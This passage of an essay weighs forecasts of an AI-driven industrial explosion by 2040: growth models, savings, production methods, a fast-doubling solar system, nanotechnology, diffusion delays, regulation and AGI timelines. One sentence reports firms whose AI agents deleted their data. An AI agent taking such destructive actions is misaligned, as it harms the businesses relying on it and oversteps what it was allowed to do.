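Here r is the highest growth rate the economy could achieve. The discount rate ρ measures impatience, including the fear that a disaster will destroy the savings. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar when η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when η is 2.

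If ρ is small, people save roughly 1/η of what they produce. Most estimates of η fall between 1 and 2, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a survey of over 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. That range implies that people would save between half and nearly all of output, so a 50% savings rate seems cautious. Today's savings rates may be a poor guide to how much people would save if many investments could double their money in two years, because few can now.

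Fear of losing everything in a war or an AI catastrophe could slow growth. With r at 0.59 and η at 1.5, a discount rate ρ of 0.1 gives growth of 0.33 a year, a doubling time of about two years. If people thought they had a good chance of such a loss and ρ rose to 0.3, growth would fall to 0.19 a year, and doubling would take more than three and a half years.

Binder doubts that the Ramsey model describes how people would behave during such a rapid change, and his 71-sector model tests different savings rates instead. Even if people consumed 80% of output, electricity would double in less than six years if there were no construction lags. Saving more reduces consumption at first but raises it later. In the model, people who save 60% to 80% of output are within a few years consuming more than those who save little, and by the eighth year they consume far more.

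The first year would still be hard to justify to voters. Several industries already supply consumers with all the output they can spare, so consumption can't rise in every category until those industries expand.

Competition is another reason to save. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years and more than seven times as much after five. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind, and in his interview with Moorhouse he argues that competition makes restraint unstable.

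This argument is stronger for countries than for companies. A government that feared its neighbour could hardly ignore a sevenfold gap in industrial capacity, while a company that reinvests everything must still expect to sell something eventually. But competition between countries could also slow growth, because tanks use steel and motors but don't produce anything. Countries in an arms race would have to divide their output between weapons now and factories that could make more weapons later.

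### Is a planner a fair model of a market?

No real economy has an all-knowing planner, but Binder calls assuming one economists' standard approach. The assumption is less strange than it looks, because prices do much of the coordinating that a planner would do. If robot makers need more gear-cutting machines than manufacturers can supply, the price of those machines rises, which gives the manufacturers a reason to expand.

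But companies can't see years ahead what each industry will need, as the planner can. A gear maker deciding in 2031 whether to build a plant for 2033 could go bankrupt if the robots worked poorly or a competitor built a plant first. Many companies would therefore wait for firm orders. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to buy the output, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. Superintelligent forecasting would help too, though companies would still be uncertain about what competitors and governments would do.

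Epoch AI's GATE model makes a similar simplification. *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, describes a single representative agent who makes all the big decisions about saving and investment. GATE's default scenario had the world economy growing 23% in 2027, while the IMF now expects 3.4%. The single agent may not explain the gap, since GATE's forecast also depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks, but an investor who knows that a boom is coming will start building long before a cautious company would.

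In December 1925 the Soviet leadership decided to develop capital goods industries before consumer goods, and within a year it was aiming to overtake the most advanced industrial countries in "a minimal historical period", according to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*. Heavy industry grew quickly, but Soviet goods were less varied than Western ones and generally worse, and the country never caught up with American output.

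So a determined state can shift its economy towards machines and metals, but it will make mistakes that Binder's planner cannot make, such as building a factory whose machines don't work. An AI system would have much better information than Soviet officials did, but it would still be running an industrial system that nobody had tried before. If mistakes and hesitation caused a two-year delay at the start, an economy that became fully automatable in 2030 would produce about 7 times today's electricity in 2040, instead of 16 times.

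## Better production methods and the physical ceiling

The planner in Binder's model spends the 2030s building factories to 2017 designs. Real companies would have little reason to copy plants with canteens, car parks and expensive machines chosen to save on wages. Better designs, many of which already exist, could make the economy double faster.

### Changes that need no new science

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of about a year. This rate assumes round-the-clock production and construction as fast as anyone has demonstrated. He then changes how the factories are built and run.

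The simplest change is to remove offices and other things that only people need. With construction lags included, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is more confident about this change than about the others. The least certain part is how much legal and accounting work would disappear along with the staff.

AI could also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. But only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could fix, such as poor management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. This leaves a gain of about 12%, and Binder assumes that half of it only saves labour, which robots have already made cheap. The effect on growth is therefore small. Forethought included a threefold gain from better-run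 firms in its estimate for AI-directed workers, but it counted the whole productivity gap between firms as fixable.

Cheaper, less durable equipment would help more. Companies now pay extra for a machine that lasts 30 years because borrowing is cheap. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, so the machine's last decades of work would be worth almost nothing. A flimsier machine would use less steel, leaving more to build other machines right away. Binder's figures suggest that this change alone could add up to 0.17 to the growth rate, about half of it from lighter buildings. However, the AI model Claude estimated how far each kind of equipment could be slimmed down, and no measurements support its numbers. The gain would be smaller if the economy grew more slowly, because durability would be worth more.

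Factories could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines. In Binder's model, the robots and chips that replace a worker cost about 8% of the worker's wage. At that price, half of all industries would cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than 50%. But economists have measured how firms respond to small wage changes, not to a 92% fall, and Binder warns against taking the results too seriously.

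Old factories provide some evidence that production with more labour and less equipment is practical. Since 1947, American companies have replaced workers with machines, so each unit of output now requires more capital. As a result, the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from the official tables has more than halved. A steelworks with fifty workers and simple equipment was expensive to run because its workers needed wages, but it might suit an economy with plenty of robots.

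Binder therefore lets the automated economy choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have changed little enough to compare, such as aluminium and electricity. The economy must adopt each method whole, so if it makes aluminium the 1972 way, it must also use 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

| Production methods | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
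| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, short-lived equipment and more robots per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Without things for people, and with old methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 products, better management and short-lived equipment, without things for people | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

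The last row is the least reliable because, for some of the 97 products, Binder could compare only inflation-adjusted sales, which may miss improvements in quality. The tables also leave out pollution, which made it unpleasant to live near a smelter in 1947.

His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take roughly twice as long to double. These rates depend on fossil fuels, since today's solar technology would hold growth below 0.64 a year however well the factories were designed.

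These methods could matter by 2040 because companies could use them in the first new plants they built. In the earlier timetable, an economy that can be fully automated in 2030 has 41 months left after quadrupling its electricity output. At a maximum rate of 1.28, with half of output reinvested, it would then double about every 13 months. By 2040 it would produce about 35 times today's electricity instead of 16 times. An economy automated in 2033 would finish quadrupling its output only a few months before 2040, so it would benefit mainly if the new methods also sped up its first two doublings.

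### Learning curves

Costs usually fall as manufacturers make more of something, because they find faults and improve their methods. Davidson and Hadshar use this pattern in their note for Forethought to estimate how quickly an industrial explosion would accelerate. If robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

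The note collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware and similar industries, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a well-known exception, at 0.2. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, and it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

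The table shows three successive rounds, starting from a doubling time of one year, with three doublings in each round.

| Round | Doubling time | Length of the round | Total increase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 64 times |
| 3 | 3 months | 9 months | 512 times |

The three rounds take five and a quarter years. Without acceleration, output would grow only 38-fold in that time. If each round kept taking half as long as the one before, output would become infinite six years after the start. Costs must therefore eventually stop falling this fast.

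The pace also depends heavily on how many doublings each round takes. The growth rate doubles after the first year if each round takes one doubling, but only after five years if each round takes five.

The argument's main weakness is that it needs everything to get cheaper, not just robots. Robot manufacturing is a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, so halving the price of robots would hardly affect its growth. Power stations and steelworks, which companies have had a century of practice at building, would have to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

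The earlier timetable leaves little time for this acceleration before 2040. If full automation becomes possible in 2030, electricity output doubles four times by 2040, which is enough for one round of three doublings and part of another. If automation comes in 2033, output doubles fewer than three times by 2040. Superintelligent engineers might cut costs sooner by improving designs without waiting for more production. We can't tell from past data how much this would help, because research and production usually grew together.

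Davidson and Hadshar also extend the curve to the point where robots run short of energy. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, the planet could support 10^14 of them, or more than 10,000 for every person. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots made by 2025. In the middle case, a billionfold increase in production would make robots a thousand times easier to build, and the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours.

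The same calculation with the fastest learning curve gives a doubling time of less than a second. No factory could work that fast, so the curve can't be extrapolated that far, and any real limit has to come from physics.

### The fastest possible power system

Energy sets one such limit, because an economy can't expand its power supply faster than the energy payback time allows, even if nothing else is scarce.

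Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades of weather. In the fourth part of his series, Binder asks how short that time could be if each panel had to last only one year. He proposes a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

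A square metre of this film would take about 1.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, or nearly 1 kWh a day, so it would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about 29 hours.

Besides panels, Binder's full design includes aluminium cables that carry electricity 1,000 kilometres and iron-air batteries that store some of it overnight. The batteries work by rusting iron and then reversing the process.

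| Part of the system | Days of output needed to pay back its energy |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Wiring, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

The panels take longer here than on their own because the system needs extra ones to cover losses in the batteries and cables. If manufacturers used only the minimum energy chemically required to make each material, the total would fall to 3.4 days.

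A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week if factories cost nothing. But someone has to build the smelters and workshops, and that takes energy too. When output is growing fast, most factories are new, so each has made only a few products over which to spread the energy used to build it. Binder includes this effect by writing

payback time = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The second term grows with g because faster growth means younger factories. If the system puts all its energy into growth, g equals 1 divided by the payback time, so

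154g² + 10.4g = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 a day. The payback time is nearly 19 days, including about 8 for the factories, and the system doubles every 13 days.

An aluminium smelter shows where these extra days come from. Building one smelting cell takes 2.6 trillion joules, and making the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62 trillion. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before making aluminium has used as much energy as building the cell did. Over a 30-year life, the energy used to build the cell would add very little to each tonne of aluminium. But when the system doubles every 13 days, the average cell is less than three weeks old, and building it nearly doubles the energy needed per tonne.

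Building the factories and processing the materials also takes time, which lengthens the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Binder tries four designs, with and without storage and long cables, and allows up to twelve days for transport and waiting between production steps. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

He also calculates that the system would take 32 days to double, instead of 13, if its factories needed as much capital as today's. Most of the improvement over today's solar farms therefore comes from the thin, short-lived design rather than from better factories.

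Some of the technology is unproven. The battery catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year, and perovskite panels are not yet made on the scale required. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories. To generate as much electricity as the world used in 2025, the panels would have to cover about 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal, and robots would have to lay new film over all of it every year. Panels generating about 100 trillion watts, nearly 30 times today's electricity output, would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, though iodine could come from seawater.

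Even if the power system could double every two weeks, the rest of the economy probably couldn't. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become more than 60 times larger in the three months it takes to process a silicon wafer.

The two-week figure is therefore a physical limit for energy, and there is little reason to expect that we would reach it by 2040. But the design could matter sooner. Even if it turned out ten times worse than Binder calculates, its payback time would be about 100 days, and solar power would no longer be the main obstacle to an economy that doubled every six months. Engineers could also test a panel meant to last one year much faster than one meant to last 25.

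### Smaller machines and atomically precise manufacturing

Small machines can often work faster than large ones. A cutting tool that moves at the same speed but has a fifth as far to go finishes in a fifth of the time. An engineer commenting on Binder's series used this idea to design a self-copying machine shop that would take about a year to double at full size. Running it day and night, using shorter-lived equipment and shrinking everything to a fifth of its size would reduce the doubling time to about five weeks.

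The shop's products would be 125 times lighter than normal ones, so some of the tiny machines would eventually have to build full-sized equipment. The engineer admits that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way. Small parts also need greater precision, and gears are already hard to make. Still, the idea needs no new physics, and companies could try parts of it in the 2030s.

The extreme version is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design requires. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed rigid machines that would work in a vacuum, pressing reactive molecules onto a surface to form strong, diamond-like materials. Larger machines would then join the pieces. By his calculations, a desktop system weighing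 about a kilogram could make about a kilogram of products an hour. If those products included all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that such machines were impossible. To control a reaction, he said, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and there isn't enough room for that many "fingers". He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they were needed.

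Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't need a finger for each atom. They would bring whole molecules together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines, called ribosomes, that build proteins by following instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. That is a fair limit on what the biological example proves, but it doesn't show that Drexler's machines, which would work in a vacuum, would fail.

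Other scientists have raised more practical problems. At room temperature, molecules shake constantly, and surfaces can rearrange themselves when atoms are added or removed. Drexler's designs rely on stiff parts to limit the shaking, but nobody has built enough of the designs to find out how often they would make mistakes. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and it called for experiments.

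People can move individual atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers used a microscope's needle to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2003, a Japanese group used mechanical force to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and replace them with others. Chemists can also fold DNA into precise shapes, but DNA is much softer than the materials Drexler had in mind.

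None of this is close to factory production. A single needle placing a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Useful production would take enormous numbers of tiny machines, and the practical way to get them would be to have the machines build one another. Nobody has yet made an artificial machine of this kind that can copy itself.

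Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion but says AI might develop it early, before robot factories have spread. This is hard to rule out, because experiments on single molecules can be quick and a superintelligent system could simulate many designs. But the system would still have to make the first tools with today's crude ones, so a forecast for 2040 shouldn't depend on early nanotechnology.

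### What fast-breeding organisms prove

Living things show that matter can copy itself much faster than any factory does now. Some bacteria double in hours. Forethought bases its estimate on animals with brains, because it considers bacteria too simple to serve as a model for machines that could rebuild an economy. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought therefore takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots.

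A commenter on Forethought's note suggested using small organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge and metamorphose into large biological robots that could build ordinary factories. Nothing alive does this. Insects such as caterpillars rearrange their own bodies, but they don't combine thousands of bodies into a larger working animal.

The comparison with animals also leaves out most of the supply chain. Flies and rats breed quickly when their food has already been grown, but a robot economy would have to collect its own energy and refine its own metals. A fairer comparison would include the fields that grow the animals' food.

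Algae avoid this objection because they live on sunlight, and the fastest kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. Machines that did these things would need batteries and cables, which account for most of the energy in his solar design. Even advanced nanotechnology would therefore take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it used all its power where it collected it.

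## Adoption, regulation and political choice

Even the thinnest solar film needs land, so before robots could unroll it, a company would have to find a landowner willing to lease the site and get government approval for the project. Binder's growth rates leave out these human decisions, which could take longer than construction.

### Between a working machine and general use

Suppose that in 2032 an electrical contractor buys a robot that can rewire an old building. The contractor first has to connect it to the firm's drawings, stock records and job schedule. Then the firm has to reorganise, because a robot that works all night saves little time if the plasterers still arrive at eight and the inspector comes only on Thursdays.

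Liability for a robot's electrical work is hard to assign. If a wall catches fire, the owner could sue the contractor, the robot's manufacturer or the developer of its AI. An insurer can't set a sensible premium until it knows how often such fires happen. The robot may also need official approval, because many places require a licensed electrician to sign off the work. Even then, tenants can refuse to let the robot in, and electricians can strike.

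These steps can delay one another. The insurer wants a safety record, but the robot can't build one until it is insured. A company that puts robots in a new factory on its own land avoids part of this problem, since it has no tenants to persuade and fewer other firms to coordinate with.

Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through an economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that diffusion will take decades for AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" is not meant to be dismissive.

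### Forty years of electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example, taken from the economic historian Paul David, is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. That share reached just over half in the early 1920s, and electricity did not clearly raise productivity until then.

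In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and changes to hiring and training. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* puts the delay between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factories at about fifty years.

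Some of this delay arose because factory owners had little reason to scrap steam engines that still worked. Old equipment would matter less in an industrial explosion. If output doubled every year, about half of all plants would be less than a year old, and designers could lay most of them out for robots from the start.

But the engineers of 1900 also didn't know what a good electric factory looked like, and they found out by building many of them. Superintelligence could do much of this work in simulation and then use the best design everywhere, though some faults would still appear only once a plant was running. So the history of electrification is a good reason to expect a delay of years, but a weaker reason to expect a forty-year delay.

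### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Their argument starts with decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still use decades-old statistical methods, largely because simple models are easier to check. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

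AI also spreads more slowly in ordinary work than the number of users suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The same study supports him on computers, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used them. User numbers and hours of use are both poor guides to an industrial explosion, which depends on how much machinery investors order.

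Their other main example is driverless cars. AlphaZero, an AI system that plays board games, became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driving software also improves with practice, but it took more than two decades because developers had to expand that practice cautiously, since mistakes on the road can kill people. Robots in a fenced-off mine could practise with much less risk to the public.

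Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides the process into four stages: better AI models, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of whole organisations. He expects adaptation to take decades and says it has not really started, even in software engineering. But he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves.

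Superintelligence in 2030 might be that kind of discontinuity, though Narayanan doesn't concede this. He argues that a laboratory breakthrough would not remove outside obstacles, such as regulation and the knowledge that professions never write down. He also doubts the usual idea of superintelligence, because he thinks people are limited mostly by their learning and tools, which AI improves.

If superintelligence did arrive, however, one of his obstacles, the unreliability of AI agents, should largely disappear, though licensing rules and lawsuits would remain. His team found that the accuracy of leading AI models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it only those tasks, but an agent that might fail at any task 30% of the time is much less useful.

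### AI workers as new recruits

Binder expects the arrival of AI workers to resemble an influx of skilled labourers more than the spread of trains or cars, so he thinks electric motors are the wrong comparison. A company doesn't need forty years to learn how to use an electrician, because the electrician already knows the trade and can ask about the rest. An AI system could do the same and, unlike a motor, could also design a better layout for the factory.

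The comparison works well for office tasks but less well for the rewiring robot, because a human electrician has a licence and can be held responsible for bad work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many companies to refuse to share sensitive data with AI developers, so what an AI system learns in one steelworks might not be available for use in others.

New companies could avoid much of the reorganisation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk suggests that firms built around AI from the start could replace much of the human judgment that older firms depend on. Narayanan calls this a key point of disagreement with his critics. In his July talk, he calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies "already dystopian" and wants policymakers to prevent it. His forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on governments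 following his advice.

An industrial explosion wouldn't require many of these companies, and most of the economy could go without the new machines. In Binder's simplest model, with the values used earlier, investing 1% of GDP a year in an automated sector would double total output in 8.7 years, or by late 2038 if investment began in 2030. At 0.1%, output would double by mid-2042. If investors were very cautious, the explosion's visible effects might therefore not appear until after 2040.

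### What has happened in software

Programming is the best early test because programmers adopted AI tools sooner than most workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that these tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which summarises their study, adds that more new applications appeared in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use.

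Narayanan has an explanation for the gap. In the Persuasion interview, he says that roughly a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing code, and a third is delivering the result, which includes testing and maintenance. If AI made the middle third 2.8 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a project would take 79% as long as before:

2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8 = 0.79

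The same engineers could then finish 27% more projects, close to the measured 30%. The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But the calculation shows why very large gains in one task can add little to the final product, since even instant coding would raise output by only 50%.

Superintelligence could speed up all three parts, so this limit probably wouldn't last. The lack of growth in total use could last longer, because making an app easier to write doesn't give anyone more time to use it. Demand for electricity and machinery is less limited by people's time, since companies would buy much of the output to make other goods.

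Other studies of programmers have had mixed results. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, a controlled study in 2023 found that an AI assistant helped people finish tasks faster, while a randomised trial in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced developers working on code they knew well. Both studies tested older tools than those available in 2026. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that activity in open-source projects jumps after they adopt AI and then declines, with no sign of a broad fall in code quality.

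Impressive demonstrations are a poor guide to what companies can use. Google said in May 2026 that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google didn't release the code for others to check.

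Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on jobs are slow, citing average American growth and unemployment below 5%. But these figures would probably look much the same a few years before an industrial explosion, because the machines that would drive it would not exist yet.

### How much a delay matters by 2040

Binder argues that slow diffusion would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it, but the length of the delay matters a great deal over only ten years. The table applies several kinds of slowdown to the earlier timetable for American electricity, in which full automation becomes possible in 2030.

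| What slows the expansion | US electricity output at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond construction time and consumption | 16 times today's |
| A two-year delay at the start | 7 times |
| A five-year delay at the start | 2.5 times |
| A permanent limit of 10% growth a year | 2.6 times |
| A ten-year delay at the start | No increase from automation |

A five-year delay removes about 85% of the output the economy would otherwise have in 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong that adoption will take decades and still describe 2040 more accurately than Binder does. If the delay were only two years, electricity output would still grow far more than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

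The delay would probably differ between industries. Hospitals and schools serve the public under strict rules, so they could easily take more than ten years to adapt. A mining company that already runs driverless trucks could move much faster. Since mines and machine factories matter most for growth, the physical economy might change sooner than the services people use every day, whereas the internet changed those services first.

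### How governments and companies could slow it down

Waiting for permits mainly delays the start of growth, as long as companies can apply for many sites at once. A fixed limit on how much new capacity officials approve each year would slow growth more, because it would prevent growth from becoming exponential. A planning office with a fixed number of inspectors could create such a limit by accident as applications double.

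Labour law could have a similar effect. Suppose a country required one licensed supervisor for every 20 robots. Once every available supervisor had 20 robots, companies could add robots only by training more supervisors, so labour would limit production again. Such a rule might be popular if machines were replacing workers quickly. Narayanan warns that the political backlash will be stronger if AI researchers simply accept that AI will do much of people's work.

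Governments can also restrict the AI systems themselves. According to Binder, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. So a government can act quickly when officials see a threat to national security, but keeping a restriction in place for years is harder, especially when it costs domestic companies money.

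*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues against restrictions of this kind in most cases. They call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather make society more resilient through ordinary policy. Their original essay gives an example from finance. After automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced limits such as automatic pauses in trading.

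That approach works when the first accident is small enough to learn from. It would be riskier in an economy that doubled every year or two, because a law that took three years to pass would apply to an industry several times larger than the one lawmakers had studied.

Companies can also choose to delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to test AI products carefully before using them to automate important work, and Narayanan says that many firms that rushed are now running into problems, such as agents deleting their data. An insurer that refused to cover unsupervised robots could slow their spread as much as a law would.

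AI developers could agree to slow down together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that slowing the technology would probably be good if there were an elegant way to do it. Without a coordinated global slowdown, he expects development to continue at "breakneck" speed. Each developer might prefer a slower pace but fear that its competitors will keep going.

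### Could a ban last?

Binder makes the same argument about governments and concludes that at least one would allow the robots. If one American state banned them, companies would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and a country that broke the agreement could become far richer within a few years.

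This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would be permanent. But even a ban that collapsed after five years would greatly change what could be built by 2040, as the table shows. The first country to refuse might also be too small to matter for some time. It would need chips, precision gears and machine tools, and would have to buy most of them from countries that had agreed to the ban.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of lasting restraint. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this restraint has required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force. It has partly worked because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best systems within months.

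An agreement to limit industrial expansion could be easier to check than an agreement to limit AI models. An automated industry needs steelworks and power stations that are visible in satellite images, and its most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML makes. Deciding what to limit would be harder than checking compliance, because the same factory could make robots for hospitals or for an army.

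The fear of falling behind also depends on how fast an automated economy would grow. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, which is true if output doubles every year from the start. In his more detailed model, the first doublings are slower. By the time the leading country has quadrupled its electricity output, a country two years behind has more than doubled its own, so the lead is less than twofold. Governments would have more time to respond than the simple calculation implies.

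If diffusion takes decades, the race matters even less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that American export controls on chips widen the lead over China by only a few months, which would make little difference to such a slow process. But governments can't know how fast diffusion will be, and one that wrongly expects it to take decades could lose its military position, so many would probably prepare for the faster case.

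### Would authoritarian states expand faster?

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could expand its industry fastest even if another country developed AGI first. It could clear land without waiting for objectors, and it could hold down consumption to pay for more machines. China would also start with high investment and a large steel industry.

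History only partly supports the idea that authoritarian states can expand production faster than democracies. The Soviet Union never caught up with American output, and its tank production grew more slowly than America's in the Second World War. That comparison is unfair to the Soviet factories, which started from a larger base and had to cope with an invasion. Still, the elected American government achieved very fast growth when voters accepted the reason for it. Persuading voters would be much harder in peacetime.

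A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out another weakness of central planning. Superintelligence might be better than markets at calculating how to use resources, but prices also reveal what people want and how much they would give up to get it. Without that information, an AI planner could work out how much wood a chair needs but not whether anyone wants the chair. This is a serious problem for a consumer economy, but it matters less in the early years of an industrial explosion, when the most useful products are machine tools and power stations.

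The podcast also discusses whether a country with twice its rival's GDP could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich economies take roughly 30 years to double, but they grow largely through better technology, while the economy in Binder's model doubles by building more factories to 2017 designs. Doubling GDP that way could give a country twice as many tanks, which would be a great advantage, but not the same as having tanks 30 years more advanced.

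Automation might also weaken citizens' power over their governments. Binder points out that this power has come partly from governments always needing citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and a fully automated economy could put any government in that position. Voters and workers would therefore have the most influence over the pace of automation early on, while factories still needed staff and a strike could close them.

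## Published forecasts and why they differ

Most forecasters think superintelligence by 2030 is possible but unlikely. They disagree at least as much about what would follow as about the timing. Estimates for the 2030s range from an economy slightly larger than today's to one 200 times its present size.

### Is 2030 a realistic date?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, gives some of the earliest dates for AGI, which it defines as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's January median for AGI as December 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then, and his colleague Eli Lifland's as January 2035. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so even Kokotajlo's January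 forecast gave it less than an even chance by the end of 2030.

In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) said its dates had become slightly earlier since its previous update. It also clarified that the dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They are therefore probably too early as forecasts of what will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

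Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, falls in between. In July 2026 about 1,900 users gave a combined date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. To qualify, the system has to assemble a model car, which requires some physical skill.

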